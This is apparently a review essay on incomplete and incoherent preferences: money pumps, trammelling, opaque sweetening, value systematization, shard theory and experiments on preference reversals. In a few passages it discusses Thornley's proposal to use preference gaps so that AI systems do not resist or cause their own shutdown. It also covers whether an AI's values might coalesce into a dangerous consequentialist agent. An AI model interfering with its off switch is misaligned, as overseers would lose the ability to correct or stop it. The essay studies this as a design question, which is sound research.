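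It is also odd that the two think ahead when they sign the contract but never again. Wentworth and Lorell reply that the preferences may have been settled in advance, for example by a designer, evolution or the process that trains an AI system.

Thornley, in a comment on the essay, objects to the veto rule itself. Suppose an agent has J3 and knows that it will be offered J2 and then, if it accepts, J1. The agent prefers J1 to J3, so under Thornley's policy it does not settle for J3 when it can get J1. It therefore accepts J2, and may then keep J2 or take J1. The agent would gain nothing from a contract, and it still has no preference between J1 and J2.

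Wentworth answered that agents often do not know what offers are coming. Thornley replied that they can still compare plans as gambles. In the pizza example, suppose a single agent prefers one plan to another if the first is better by John's or David's utilities and worse by neither. Leaving out coin tosses, the agent has four plans to compare before the runs begin.

| Plan | John's total | David's total |
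|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 150 | 200 |
| Swap mushroom for anchovy only | 140 | 220 |
| Swap anchovy for pepperoni only | 190 | 180 |
| Accept both swaps | 180 | 200 |

The agent will not refuse both swaps, because accepting both is better. It has no preference among the other three plans. It can therefore avoid the waste without deciding how anchovy compares with mushroom or pepperoni. But it has to plan before it knows which pizza it will get. If it first considers the swaps when it already has mushroom and has no chance of getting pepperoni, it has no reason to swap the mushroom for anchovy.

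Thornley argues that the possible loss gives an agent no reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. An agent that looks ahead can avoid the loss without changing its preferences, and one that doesn't look ahead never notices the loss. Thornley accepts, however, that a far-sighted designer of a short-sighted agent may do well to fill the gaps.

Even then, the designer must expect some offers more than others. Suppose the agent has to choose between J1 and J2. Later it can swap either J2 for J1 plus a dollar or J1 for J2 plus a dollar, and the designer thinks the two offers equally likely. Whichever job the agent takes, it has an even chance of missing a better version of that job. If the chances are 60 and 40 per cent, the designer can reduce the risk to 40 per cent by fixing the agent's choice. An agent that knew which offer was coming could avoid the risk altogether.

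Thornley's reply removes one reason for an agent to fill the gaps in its preferences, but gives it no reason to keep them. He concedes that filling a gap would not lead the agent to choose anything it now disprefers, so it may not mind if someone fills them. This matters to him because he hopes to use gaps to design AI systems that neither resist shutdown nor try to cause it.

### Do gaps close as the agent makes choices?

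An agent that never decides to fill the gaps in its preferences may still come to act as if its preferences were complete. If it has given up J1 for J2, Thornley's policy makes it refuse J3, just as it would if it preferred J2 to J3. After enough choices, such constraints might leave it with no freedom. Petersen calls this *trammelling* in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, and examines how far trammelling can go when an agent follows Dynamic Strong Maximality.

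Petersen argues that gaps don't push an agent towards a complete ranking if it foresees its choices or can at least assign probabilities to them. Such an agent chooses among whole plans, and it could have chosen any acceptable one. He compares it to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it has not acquired a preference for hay. Likewise, the agent that refuses J3 is carrying out a plan to get J2, and it could just as well have planned to keep J1. Petersen acknowledges that this is a conceptual argument and not a formal result.

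Wentworth objects that the agent has done all its trammelling at the start, and once it has a plan, it acts as if it had a complete ranking that fits the plan. Petersen replies that this ranking may not predict what the agent does in a separate choice. The agent might choose J2 over J1 plus a dollar in one case, and J1 plus a dollar over J2 plus a dollar in another. No complete and transitive ranking on which more money is better allows both choices. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, similarly show that someone forced to choose between options she cannot compare may look irrational, because she may reverse her choice when she faces them again.

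Petersen and Wentworth can both be right. The agent keeps its gaps, but for any one plan there is a complete ranking that would have led to the same behaviour. Petersen's point matters if we want to know whether the agent must change what it cares about. But if we are relying on gaps to stop an AI system from interfering with its off switch, we need to know what it will do once it has a plan. Petersen notes that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions meant to control this, but had not yet worked out how they combine with his own rule.

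Surprises, by contrast, can close a gap that none of the agent's plans had settled. Suppose the agent thinks it is making a final choice between J1 and J2, takes J2, and then gets an unexpected offer of J3. It has no preference between J2 and J3. But it could have had J1, which it prefers to J3, so an extended version of Petersen's rule requires it to keep J2.

He proves limits on how far this can go when chance plays no part:

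- If the surprise brings no new options, only new ways of reaching old ones, the agent stays as free as it was.
- If there are new options and the agent's preferences are transitive, it stays free to choose between any options that it does not rank against each other and does not rank below anything else.
- If the options also fall into classes, so that the agent can compare any two in the same class but none in different classes, then it stays free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes.

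For example, an agent might rank jobs in the same city by pay but be unable to compare jobs in different cities. If it has offers from three cities, it will always be free to choose the best-paid offer from any of them, however many surprises it meets.

The four jobs do not fall into such classes, because the agent can compare J4 with both J1 and J2 but cannot compare J1 with J2. The second result still applies. The agent ranks nothing above J1 or J2, so the gap between them will not close unless something better than one of them becomes available. It ranks J3 below J1 and J4 below J2, so its other two gaps may close. This trammelling is fairly mild, since it restricts the agent only when one of the options is worse than something else it could have had.

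### Gaps and gambles

Uncertainty can also push an agent to fill gaps in its preferences, even without any trades. Suppose the agent has no preference between J1 and J2, even if one pays a dollar more, and must choose between two lotteries.

| Coin | Plain lottery | Sweetened lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | J1 | J2 plus $1 |
| Tails | J2 | J1 plus $1 |

Philosophers call this *opaque sweetening*, a case Caspar Hare described in 2010. However the coin lands, the agent will not prefer the job and extra dollar it gets from the sweetened lottery to the job it would have got from the plain one. But the sweetened lottery offers the same chances of the same two jobs, plus a dollar either way.

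Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) that the agent must prefer the sweetened lottery, as Bader had argued in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017). By the principle of *stochastic dominance*, one gamble is better than another if, for every possible outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome a higher chance. For example, if a fair coin is flipped, a gamble that pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails is better than one that pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails, even though the second pays more on tails.

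The opposing view is that the agent need not prefer a gamble if it is certain that it will not prefer the result. One argument for this is that the agent may defer to its better-informed future self, which will have no preference. Francis and Gustafsson reply that it is not always right to defer. For example, suppose one lottery gives J1 plus a dollar on heads and plain J1 on tails, and another does the reverse. The agent is certain to prefer one result to the other after the toss, but it should be indifferent between the lotteries before the toss.

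Another argument is that gambles matter only because of their outcomes, so any state in which the agent prefers neither outcome should count as neutral. Francis and Gustafsson show that this reasoning leads to a circle.

| Roll | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | J1 plus $1 | J1 | J2 |
| 3 or 4 | J2 | J1 plus $1 | J1 |
| 5 or 6 | J1 | J2 | J1 plus $1 |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 on a roll of 1 or 2, and the other rolls are neutral. Likewise, gamble 2 is better than gamble 3, and gamble 3 is better than gamble 1. An agent that chose by this rule would have a circle of strict preferences and be vulnerable to a forcing pump, although its preferences over the jobs themselves contain no circle.

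A more cautious rule allows, but doesn't require, the agent to have no preference between the plain and sweetened lotteries. Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible theory with such a rule violates transitivity. Suppose a third lottery gives J2 on heads and J1 on tails. The agent should presumably be indifferent between this lottery and the plain one. It prefers the sweetened lottery to the third, because the sweetened lottery pays a dollar more however the coin lands. Transitivity then requires the agent to prefer the sweetened lottery to the plain one. If it doesn't, it violates transitivity, which Doody says exposes it to money pumps. But its preferences over these three lotteries are still strongly acyclic, so a forcing pump that uses only these lotteries would fail.

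Someone might deny that the agent should be indifferent between the plain lottery and its mirror image, since the agent cannot compare J1 with J2. Francis and Gustafsson respond by adding an option that is worse than both jobs in every respect, such as a job with low pay and no free evenings. They assume that if a fair coin decides between the bad job and J1, the agent doesn't care which side brings which job, and likewise for the bad job and J2. They then compare four gambles with three equally likely states.

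| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | J1 | J2 | Bad job |
| B | Bad job | J2 | J1 |
| C | J2 | Bad job | J1 |
| D | J2 | J1 | Bad job |

Each gamble is the previous one with the bad job swapped with either J1 or J2. The agent can ignore the state that stays the same (decision theorists call this the *sure-thing principle*), so it is indifferent between each gamble and the next. By transitivity, it is indifferent between A and D, which differ only in that J1 and J2 are swapped. It should therefore be indifferent between the plain lottery and its mirror image.

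Francis and Gustafsson grant that transitivity may be less compelling if gaps are rational. Even if their argument succeeds, it does not require the agent to rank J1 against J2. The two lotteries offer the same number of free evenings on average, and the sweetened one pays a dollar more, so the agent can prefer the sweetened lottery for the sake of something it already cares about.

In the pizza contract, an agent that accepts stochastic dominance will prefer a 40% chance of mushroom, 50% of anchovy and 10% of pepperoni to a 50% chance each of mushroom and anchovy. It therefore has a reason to adopt a plan with the first set of chances from the start, even if it never ranks anchovy against mushroom.

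### Two dimensions at once

Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, describes a problem that stochastic dominance does not settle. Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. Each extra marble is worth as much to her as the last, the same is true of matchsticks, and she neither likes nor dislikes risk. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, nor between keeping what she has and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. Someone offers to toss a coin to decide which trade she makes. Should she prefer the toss to keeping what she has?

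On average, Mira would gain one marble and one matchstick from the toss, which suggests that she should prefer it to what she has. But she does not prefer either possible result to what she has. Under a principle that Lederman calls *Negative Dominance*, someone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some prize in the first to some prize in the second. Mira would then have no reason to prefer the toss.

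Lederman shows that Negative Dominance conflicts with two other plausible principles. He calls the first *Unidimensional Expectations*: if only the number of marbles or only the number of matchsticks in a gamble is uncertain, Mira is indifferent between the gamble and its average result. The second is *Independence*: if she likes one gamble at least as much as another, she still does when each is mixed with a third in the same proportion.

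1. Mira is indifferent between what she has and an even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks. The same goes for four marbles.
2. By Independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and the roll of a four-sided die that decides whether she gains four matchsticks, loses four matchsticks, gains four marbles or loses four marbles.
3. Now add four marbles to the result in which she loses matchsticks, and four matchsticks to the result in which she loses marbles. She prefers this improved die roll to what she has.
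4. Two of its results gain her four matchsticks, and they cost her either no marbles or four. She is indifferent between an even chance of these and gaining four matchsticks for two marbles. The other two results are likewise worth the same to her as gaining four marbles for two matchsticks.
5. By Independence, she is indifferent between the improved die roll and the original coin toss. She therefore prefers the toss to what she has.

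One way out is to give up Negative Dominance. An agent with gaps can have a set of utility functions and prefer one gamble to another if its expected utility is higher on every function in the set. The toss has the higher expected utility on any function that gives marbles and matchsticks constant positive values. Francis and Gustafsson also reject Negative Dominance. In their example, one job pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, and the alternative is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. Someone could reasonably prefer the certain package because it beats the gamble's average of $150,000 and 30 days in both respects, without preferring it to either package the gamble could give.

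Another way out is to give up Independence. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) proves that gaps like Mira's are consistent with Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance. In the paper's theory, she values a gamble at its average result if she can rank all its possible prizes against one another. Lederman is not fully satisfied with either way out. If Mira keeps Independence, she must prefer the toss for some reason other than preferring one of its prizes, but it is not clear why Independence should fail for someone who is neutral about risk.

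Mira could instead fill the gaps in her preferences, since complete preferences can satisfy all three principles. Lederman thinks the puzzle is some evidence that rationality requires completeness, but not strong evidence. The problem may lie in how to compare gambles, and that need not affect how to compare lives or jobs. It is also hard to see what reason Mira would have to form a preference between two options if neither is better.

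Gambles close the gaps in the jobs example if the agent is neutral about risk and values each extra dollar as much as the last, and likewise each extra evening. A coin toss between J1 and J3 gives an average of $80,000 and two free evenings, which is exactly what J2 offers. Because the agent can rank J1 against J3, it is indifferent between the toss and J2, even in Lederman's theory without Independence. By stochastic dominance, it also prefers J1 to the toss and the toss to J3, so it must rank J1 above J2 and J2 above J3. The same argument with a toss between J2 and J4 shows that it must rank J3 above J4. This closes all three gaps, so the agent ranks the jobs by pay.

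Each step from J1 to J4 trades $10,000 for one evening. If the agent values an evening at less than that, it should rank all four jobs by pay, and if it values an evening at more, it should rank them all by evenings. The agent may also have no settled exchange rate, perhaps because an evening is worth somewhere between $8,000 and $12,000 to it. But then it would have no preference between J1 and J3 either, since moving between them makes the same trade twice. To keep its three gaps, this agent would have to withdraw its other three judgments. An agent that values the second free evening more than the fourth does not face the same pressure.

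## If exploitation does not demand simplicity, what would?

Preferences can be safe from money pumps without following any rule. There are 24 ways to rank the four jobs from best to worst without ties, and all of them protect the agent equally well. The agent pays only for swaps that take it up the ranking, so it can never end up back where it started. Ranking the jobs by pay is one of the 24 ways, and so is J3 ≻ J1 ≻ J4 ≻ J2, an order the agent could have picked at random.

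By contrast, the agent's original habit is a short rule that covers any number of jobs, but it produces cyclic preferences.

Avoiding circles does make preferences somewhat simpler. The agent could answer the six comparisons in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but only 24 of these contain no circle, so specifying one of them takes about 4.6 bits instead of 6. With twenty jobs, it takes about 61 bits instead of 190. The rule that more pay is better takes about five bits. The threat of a money pump rules out every set of answers that contains a circle, but it does not favour the five-bit ranking over any of the 61-bit ones.

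Coherent values can be odd. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on every other day. Its values don't conflict, so it has no obvious reason of its own to change them. In a more extreme example from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, a creature twitches on the ground, and its utility function assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of twitches and 0 to any other history of the world. The creature is coherent even if the sequence would take many pages to write down.

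Grace accepts that such a creature is possible, but adds that an agent is not coherent just because someone can invent preferences that fit its behaviour. Suppose a program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than the $5 membership offered. The program might do this because it likes agreeing to things. But if it wants a good membership and to save money, and weighs the two differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. That reason comes from the conflict between its preferences, and would be the same if those preferences were simple.

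### New cases and unexpected offers

One argument for systematic ethics is that a rule can rank a job nobody has thought of yet, while a list of judgments covers only the options on it. Carlsmith finds this argument incomplete because people usually have some intuition about a new case once they meet it. If they have none, they can deal with the case when it comes up, and some of the stranger examples in philosophy may never come up.

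An agent with a coherent ranking can also rank a new job quickly. To add a twenty-first job to a ranking of twenty, it compares the new job with one near the middle, then with one near the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Five comparisons are always enough, and no circle can form if the agent infers the rest of its preferences by transitivity.

The drawback is that a new job's place in the ranking can depend on which existing job the agent compares it with first. Suppose the agent has the patched ranking J2 ≻ J1 ≻ J4 ≻ J3, still compares jobs by its old habit, and is offered a job paying $50,000 with five free evenings. If it starts with J4, it prefers the new job for the extra evening, then prefers J1 to the new job for the pay, so it places the new job between J1 and J4. If it starts with J3, it prefers J3 for the pay and places the new job last. If it instead follows the principle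 "more pay is better", it places the new job last wherever it starts.

But a rule that settles every choice may settle some of them badly. This one also ranks a job with $91,000 and no free evenings above all four offers, a case the agent may never have considered when it adopted the rule. Carlsmith compares systematic ethics to drawing a curve through data. Statisticians prefer a smooth curve to one that passes through every point because it usually predicts new data better. If there is no moral truth to predict, it isn't clear why anyone should prefer smooth curves in ethics. The agent might want to predict its own future judgments, but the best guide to those is its old habit, including its circular preferences.

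Unexpected offers give the agent a stronger reason to change, though not to simplify. An agent with gaps in its preferences has to remember what it has turned down, and an unexpected offer can still leave it with no option its policy allows. An agent with a complete ranking doesn't need to remember past offers or foresee future ones, because it can take whatever ranks higher and refuse everything else. The arbitrary ranking J3 ≻ J1 ≻ J4 ≻ J2 works as well as ranking by pay.

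Trading in a circle may also not always be a mistake if the agent learns something along the way. In a dialogue Carlsmith imagines, a critic describes someone who pays to exchange a circus ticket for an opera ticket, hears that the star singer is ill, and pays to change back. That seems reasonable, since the news was about how good the opera would be.

The critic's other case is harder. A woman prefers having a moderately happy child to having no child, and prefers having no child to having a very happy one who needs an expensive operation. If she had a child and the operation were available, she would feel obliged to pay for it. She pays to become pregnant, learns that the operation exists and pays for it, then learns that the pregnancy has not begun and pays to avoid it. She has paid three times to end up where she started, but it is hard to say when she was irrational. Carlsmith suggests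 counting a broken obligation as part of the outcome, and the critic worries that with enough redescription no preferences would ever count as circular. They disagree about which outcomes are the same, and simpler preferences would not settle that disagreement.

### Memory and speed

Exceptions take up memory, and searching through them takes time. The memory is trivial in the jobs example, since eight bytes can hold any ranking of twenty jobs. Time may matter more. In *Value Formation*, Thane Ruthenis imagines an agent with a long list of rules for particular situations. While it is still finding the rules that apply and resolving the conflicts between them, somebody hits it with a club and takes its food. Ngo makes a similar point in *Value systematization* with the example of religious scholars who argue endlessly over how each old rule applies to modern life.

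However, the agent can save time by using the simple rule without adopting it as its sole value. With the patched ranking of twenty jobs, it could go by pay when it is in a hurry and consult the list otherwise. The two methods disagree on only ten of the 190 pairs, all of them neighbours on the pay scale. But because the agent prefers J2 to J1 when it has time and J1 to J2 when it is in a hurry, a broker who controls the deadline could charge it for both swaps. It can protect itself by refusing to swap similar jobs when it is in a hurry.

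Ruthenis points out that an agent can simplify its preferences without changing any of its choices by deleting a value that other values always outweigh. Suppose the agent slightly prefers offices with a view, but pay or evenings always decide the matter. Forgetting about views would then save effort. The agent can't drop free evenings in the same way, because they decide three of its six original comparisons.

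### Learning, makers and competition

An agent may also end up with simple values without having any reason to want them. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights in many small steps. This process tends to favour simple solutions, and developers often add penalties that strengthen the tendency. Ngo thinks training could systematize an AI system's values in this way. He adds that if training rewards a system for accurately describing its intentions before it acts, the system may come to favour intentions it can describe and justify quickly.

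Other features of training preserve existing values. Small training steps change a network's values slowly, and values stored in its early layers may be especially hard to alter. Developers may also want stability, since sudden shifts in a system's values would make it unreliable. Ngo expects early AI systems with general intelligence to be more conservative than people, because brains are much more limited in size and data and so have a greater need for simplicity. A bias towards simplicity also wouldn't necessarily remove circular preferences, as the agent's short but circular habit shows.

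Grace describes three ways arguments for coherence could affect an agent. The agent might reform itself to stop losing things it values, its makers or a selection process might make it more coherent, or coherent agents might outcompete others. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also by Grace, says that to reform itself, an agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its preferences. The risk of loss must also be large enough to deserve its attention, and the agent must respond by seeking coherence instead of, say, concluding that losing money is good.

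These pressures may be weak. Grace notes that people still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, though she adds that social life may have rewarded some inconsistency, such as hypocrisy.

If an agent reforms, Grace expects it to resemble its old self with less internal conflict. A creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. It gains by wasting less effort, like two drivers with different destinations who stop taking turns at the wheel. A small change to one price can achieve this, so the prediction fits local repair at least as well as compression.

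Makers may push an agent's preferences further than avoiding exploitation requires, but towards their own preferences, simple or not. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI system then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you would have done better using the same price. The system's preferences were coherent, but you have a reason to change them because they differ from yours. If yours are complicated, the change may make the system's more complicated too.

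Competition also favours agents for what they prefer rather than for how simple their preferences are. Suppose three agents choose among the four jobs. The first goes by pay and earns $90,000, the second uses the patched ranking and earns $80,000, and the third goes by evenings and earns $60,000. If they need money to survive, the first has an advantage over the second. But the second has an advantage over the third, whose rule is as simple as the first agent's.

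### Why care about the generator?

In a comment on Ngo's essay, Ruthenis asks why an agent would want to systematize its values. Suppose it values X, Y and Z for their own sake, and then discovers a simple principle W that generates all three. It still cares about X, Y and Z, so it may use W as a shortcut and check now and then that W still serves them, but it has no reason to start caring about W instead. It would need to value systematization itself strongly enough to override its other values combined.

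Ruthenis had argued in *Value Formation* that agents would merge their values, partly to avoid exploitation. In one example, a man who grows up loving expensive cars and silk pillows concludes that he really values status, and would then happily trade them for yachts and champagne. By the time of the comment, Ruthenis explained such changes differently. Someone who cares about Alice and Bob may find it efficient, when thinking about whole countries, to aim at the welfare of people in general, but only as a means of helping Alice and Bob. People tend to forget this and start to value the general aim for its own sake, but an ideal agent would remember that it is a means.

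Ngo agrees that forgetting is probably part of the explanation. He thinks the larger part is that unsystematic values are *underdefined*. His example is a deontologist, someone who judges acts by moral rules and not just by their consequences. She may think it right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from several people towards one, but wrong to push someone onto the tracks for the same purpose. She may also think it makes no moral difference whether she uses a lever or her hands. Until she does some philosophy, her values give no definite answer. She can leave them that way, or simplify them and accept that they may change a great deal. Ngo expects capable minds to notice and correct parts of their thinking that do not make sense.

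Ruthenis replies that when real deontologists' rules conflict, they hesitate but still choose, as if each rule had a utility function and they were maximising the sum. Ngo answers that the choice then depends on how much weight each rule gets, so the problem remains. Rules conflict in only a small share of the cases they cover, so a deontologist's judgments in ordinary cases do little to determine the weights.

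Another commenter suggests that the deontologist could add a special case, such as "in this situation, rule X beats rule Y", and that each such decision would refine what the rules mean. Expert chess players learn in a similar way, by adding exceptions to their early principles until hardly any hold without exception. Someone else objects that chess players have one underlying aim, to win. The first commenter replies that people can learn from any feedback, including a feeling that one choice was better than another.

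Adding special cases is local repair, and it answers Ngo's complaint in the cases the agent has decided. The original circle of preferences doesn't determine which of the four jobs the agent should take. Reversing J3 ≻ J2 does, without a general principle. Ngo's argument gives the agent a reason to settle its conflicts, but it favours a simple principle only when there are too many conflicts to settle one at a time, or when the agent wants answers before the cases arise.

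By the end of the exchange, Ngo claims that agents will systematize their values to the extent that they value simplicity, and also to the extent that they want well-defined preferences over a wide range of situations and have an incomplete picture of the world. Ruthenis accepts that this can happen but doubts that it matters much. The more a simplification changes an agent's values, the more the agent must care about simplicity to accept it, and the simplest possible set of values is an empty one.

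Another reader notes that people often follow whichever value feels stronger at the moment, asks why they don't always do so, and suggests less flattering reasons for their interest in moral systems. Philosophers may gain status from theories that are simple and fit many intuitions, and simple values make it easier for people to show their community that they hold the approved ones. If those are the main reasons, the human habit of systematizing is weak evidence that agents that don't compete for status would do the same.

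### The price of coherence

As Carlsmith points out, the agent has to give up at least one preference that it really holds to become coherent, which arguments from money pumps can obscure. The 24 coherent rankings of the four jobs differ greatly in how many of the original six judgments they reverse.

| Judgments reversed | Number of rankings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 1 | J2 ≻ J1 ≻ J4 ≻ J3 |
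| 2 | 6 | J1 ≻ J3 ≻ J2 ≻ J4 |
| 3 | 10 | J1 ≻ J2 ≻ J3 ≻ J4 |
| 4 | 6 | J4 ≻ J1 ≻ J2 ≻ J3 |
| 5 | 1 | J3 ≻ J4 ≻ J1 ≻ J2 |

Any of these rankings would save the agent the dollar lost to the broker, so that saving is no reason to choose one ranking over another. Carlsmith notes that each coherent agent a person could become would want the extra money, but that the person is not yet any of them. Choosing at random is less arbitrary, but a random choice among these 24 rankings would reverse three judgments on average.

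Someone might reply that the agent's preferences are like people with their own goals, who would all gain by agreeing on a rate of exchange. Carlsmith finds this picture useful at times, but thinks it can add structure that isn't there. The preference J3 ≻ J2 may be just a disposition to choose J3 when the alternative is J2, rather than part of a general wish for more evenings. In that case, it has no further goal that an agreed rate could advance.

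Even if coherence is worth something, the agent still has to ask how much. Carlsmith suggests that people who want more money or influence might do better to practise public speaking or go for a jog than to make their preferences coherent. The value of a repair depends on the chance of meeting a broker and on what the broker could take. Suppose the agent would pay $500 to avoid reversing J3 ≻ J2. If it could lose a million dollars to a pump like Gustafsson's, the repair is worth making once the chance of this exceeds one in 2,000. If it could lose only one dollar, avoiding that loss is never enough reason to make the repair.

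This calculation assumes that the agent can put a steady price on its preference, which an agent with circular preferences may be unable to do. Carlsmith's deeper objection is similar. Saying that an agent has an incentive to become coherent treats it as if it already had a settled goal that coherence would serve, when it still has to decide whether to become an agent with such a goal.

He is also unsatisfied with the idea that people should be consistent simply because they like consistency. Consistency would then be only one value among many, and a fairly minor one compared with suffering or death. He distinguishes incoherent preferences from outright contradictions, which are impossible whatever anyone likes. Nobody can both buy a suit and not buy it, but an agent can have circular preferences, so it needs some further reason to give them up.

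### Knowing what one's values add up to

Carlsmith gives his own reasons in a second essay, *Seeing more whole*. One is that people should know which combinations of values are possible. He imagines someone who answers a question a day about population ethics, which concerns how to value worlds with different numbers of people or animals.

- On Monday, she agrees that it would be good to improve every life in a utopia and also add a vast number of lizards whose lives are barely worth living.
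- On Tuesday, she agrees that it would be better still to have a world with the same population in which everyone is a barely happy lizard, as long as welfare is higher on average and more equal.
- On Wednesday, she says that the utopia is obviously better than a world of barely happy lizards.
- On Thursday, she says that her preferences do not run in a circle.

Nobody tries to take her money, and each answer sounds sensible. But no consistent set of values fits all four answers, so she is wrong about what she values. She may go on to criticise other people's views for their uncomfortable implications, believing that her own have none. Similarly, an agent that compares jobs two at a time may believe that it has balanced pay and evenings sensibly, and never notice that it prefers some other job to each of the four.

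Another reason to want a simple principle is that people should know what they are promoting. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of welfare, can at least say what that is. Someone who only says that values are complicated may be unable to tell what their choices add up to, and so cannot endorse or reject it. People can also be wrong about principles they have stated clearly, like the slaveholder in Carlsmith's example who declares that all men are created equal.

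The third reason concerns what kind of person to become. Suppose someone is horrified by a dog in a cramped crate but unmoved by a pig in the same conditions. She looks for a rule that explains her reactions and finds that she cares about the animals her culture happens to protect. The rule is short and accurate, but she may reject it as soon as she sees it. She might decide that what matters is suffering and stop eating pork, even if she never feels as strongly about pigs. Carlsmith would still say she cares about them, because people partly settle what they value by what they choose to do.

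These are reasons to look for a short description of one's values, but not necessarily to adopt one. If the agent with the four jobs can state its old habit in a sentence, it can see what causes the circles. It can then decide how much pay a free evening is worth, or reverse one judgment and leave the rest alone. Carlsmith warns against simplifying oneself, or killing off parts of oneself, to be easier to understand. He also treats self-understanding as one good that a person has to weigh against others, such as jogging.

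### Values that resist reflection

Some theorists doubt that an agent guided by its current values would replace them with a simple principle. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises a theory by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, in which human values are *shards*, or influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. In one of their examples, someone tells a joke and enjoys seeing a friend smile. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, and over time the person comes to value the friendship. In another, a baby who likes juice learns to grab the pouch, then to move towards it, and then to work out where it might be.

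According to *Broad Picture of Human Values*, shards include preferences for their own continuation, which would help explain why people want a future in which they remain themselves. Turner describes how this could work. An agent's present values influence its decisions, including decisions about what to think about. If its love of free evenings is active while it considers the rule "more pay is better", it will foresee a life without free evenings and hesitate.

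The same mechanism can also remove values. Turner imagines a man who is kind almost everywhere but becomes violently angry in one holiday home. If he knows this, he will stay away from the house and try to get rid of the anger, because it conflicts with his other values.

Soares thinks that one cannot predict which values will survive reflection without knowing how the agent resolves its conflicts. Most people could not kill a hundred thousand others one after another, but some could order a bombing that killed as many. Someone who noticed this might conclude that they should care more about distant victims, or less about people nearby. The strength of a feeling is not a reliable guide either. A person may greatly enjoy mocking political opponents, feel only a faint unease about it, and on reflection side with the unease.

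Ngo is broadly sympathetic to shard theory, but thinks that shards could form coalitions that leave other shards with almost no power. Writing as ricraz in *ricraz's Shortform*, he objects to Pope and Turner's claim that shards are not full agents. He thinks ordinary concerns, such as caring about other people's welfare, can combine into something much more like an agent, which pursues utilitarian goals and judges everything by its consequences. He therefore does not accept shards as evidence that the danger from AI is very small.

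A coalition of values can sideline another value without weakening it. Suppose salary, pension and free evenings influence the agent with strengths of 2, 2 and 3, and the strongest influence decides. The agent then chooses free evenings over either salary or pension. If it comes to see salary and pension as two forms of lifetime income, with a combined strength of 4, it chooses income whenever the two conflict, even though it cares about free evenings as much as before.

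The agent's love of evenings might have prevented the merger, but only if that love was active at the time. *Value Formation* gives the example of someone who enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them, but is frightened when one is nearby. While living in a country with few spiders, this person concludes "I like spiders", and then moves to a country full of them. If the fear had been active as often as the enjoyment, the person might have concluded that spiders are interesting but unnerving. Similarly, an agent that reviews its values while comparing pension plans may settle on different values than if it had reviewed them at the end of a free evening.

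## What do people do when shown that their choices are inconsistent?

Economists have used two methods to test how people respond to inconsistency in their own choices. Some take money from people whose choices conflict and watch what they do next. Others point out the conflict and let people choose again.

### Reversals and money pumps

The usual starting point is *preference reversal*, in which many people would rather play a safe bet than a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. In a typical pair from Braga's review *Preference Reversal* (2003), the safe bet has 35 chances in 36 of winning $4, and the long shot has a much smaller chance of winning $16. Suppose someone prefers to play the safe bet but prices it at $3 and the long shot at $5. Her judgments form a circle: the long shot is as good as $5, $5 is better than $3, $3 is as good as the safe bet, and the safe bet is better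 than the long shot. If she would buy as well as sell at these prices, a broker can swap her long shot for the safe bet, buy the safe bet from her for $3, and sell her the long shot for $5. She then has her original bet and $2 less.

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported that people sometimes choose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. When people played or sold the bets for real, 32 per cent of their choices showed this pattern and only 5 per cent showed the opposite one. Careless slips alone would not explain such a lopsided result. The economists Grether and Plott tried to discredit the finding, but their results strengthened it. Of their subjects' choices of the safe bet, 56 per cent conflicted with the prices when everyone got a fixed fee, and 70 per cent did when the bets were real. When subjects in an experiment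 by Pommerehne and colleagues went through all the tasks a second time, the reversals became only slightly rarer, by an amount that could have been chance.

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, ran a money pump on people who showed preference reversals, and the reversals subsided. A person can remove the conflict between her choice and her stated prices by changing either one. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that people stopped reversing their preferences by lowering their stated prices.

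Cherry and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether imposing market-like discipline in one setting would make people more consistent in another setting without it. It did, even when the second setting involved hypothetical choices and lotteries over environmental outcomes.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation of reversals suggests why. They thought that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting down for the odds, but not far enough. This inflates the price of a long shot much more than that of a safe bet. Someone who learns to adjust further has corrected a habit that produces many circular preferences, so the correction should also work for bets she hasn't seen. Such a correction is broader than withdrawing one judgment but much narrower than adopting a single principle for everything. The lower prices may also reflect caution, however, since anyone who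 has just lost money by overpricing a bet has a reason to go lower.

Few people meet a trader who seeks out their inconsistencies. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, note that such exploitation is unlike an ordinary market. Ordinary trading may still have some effect, since List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, report considerable evidence that market experience makes people more rational.

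### Accepting a rule and then breaking it

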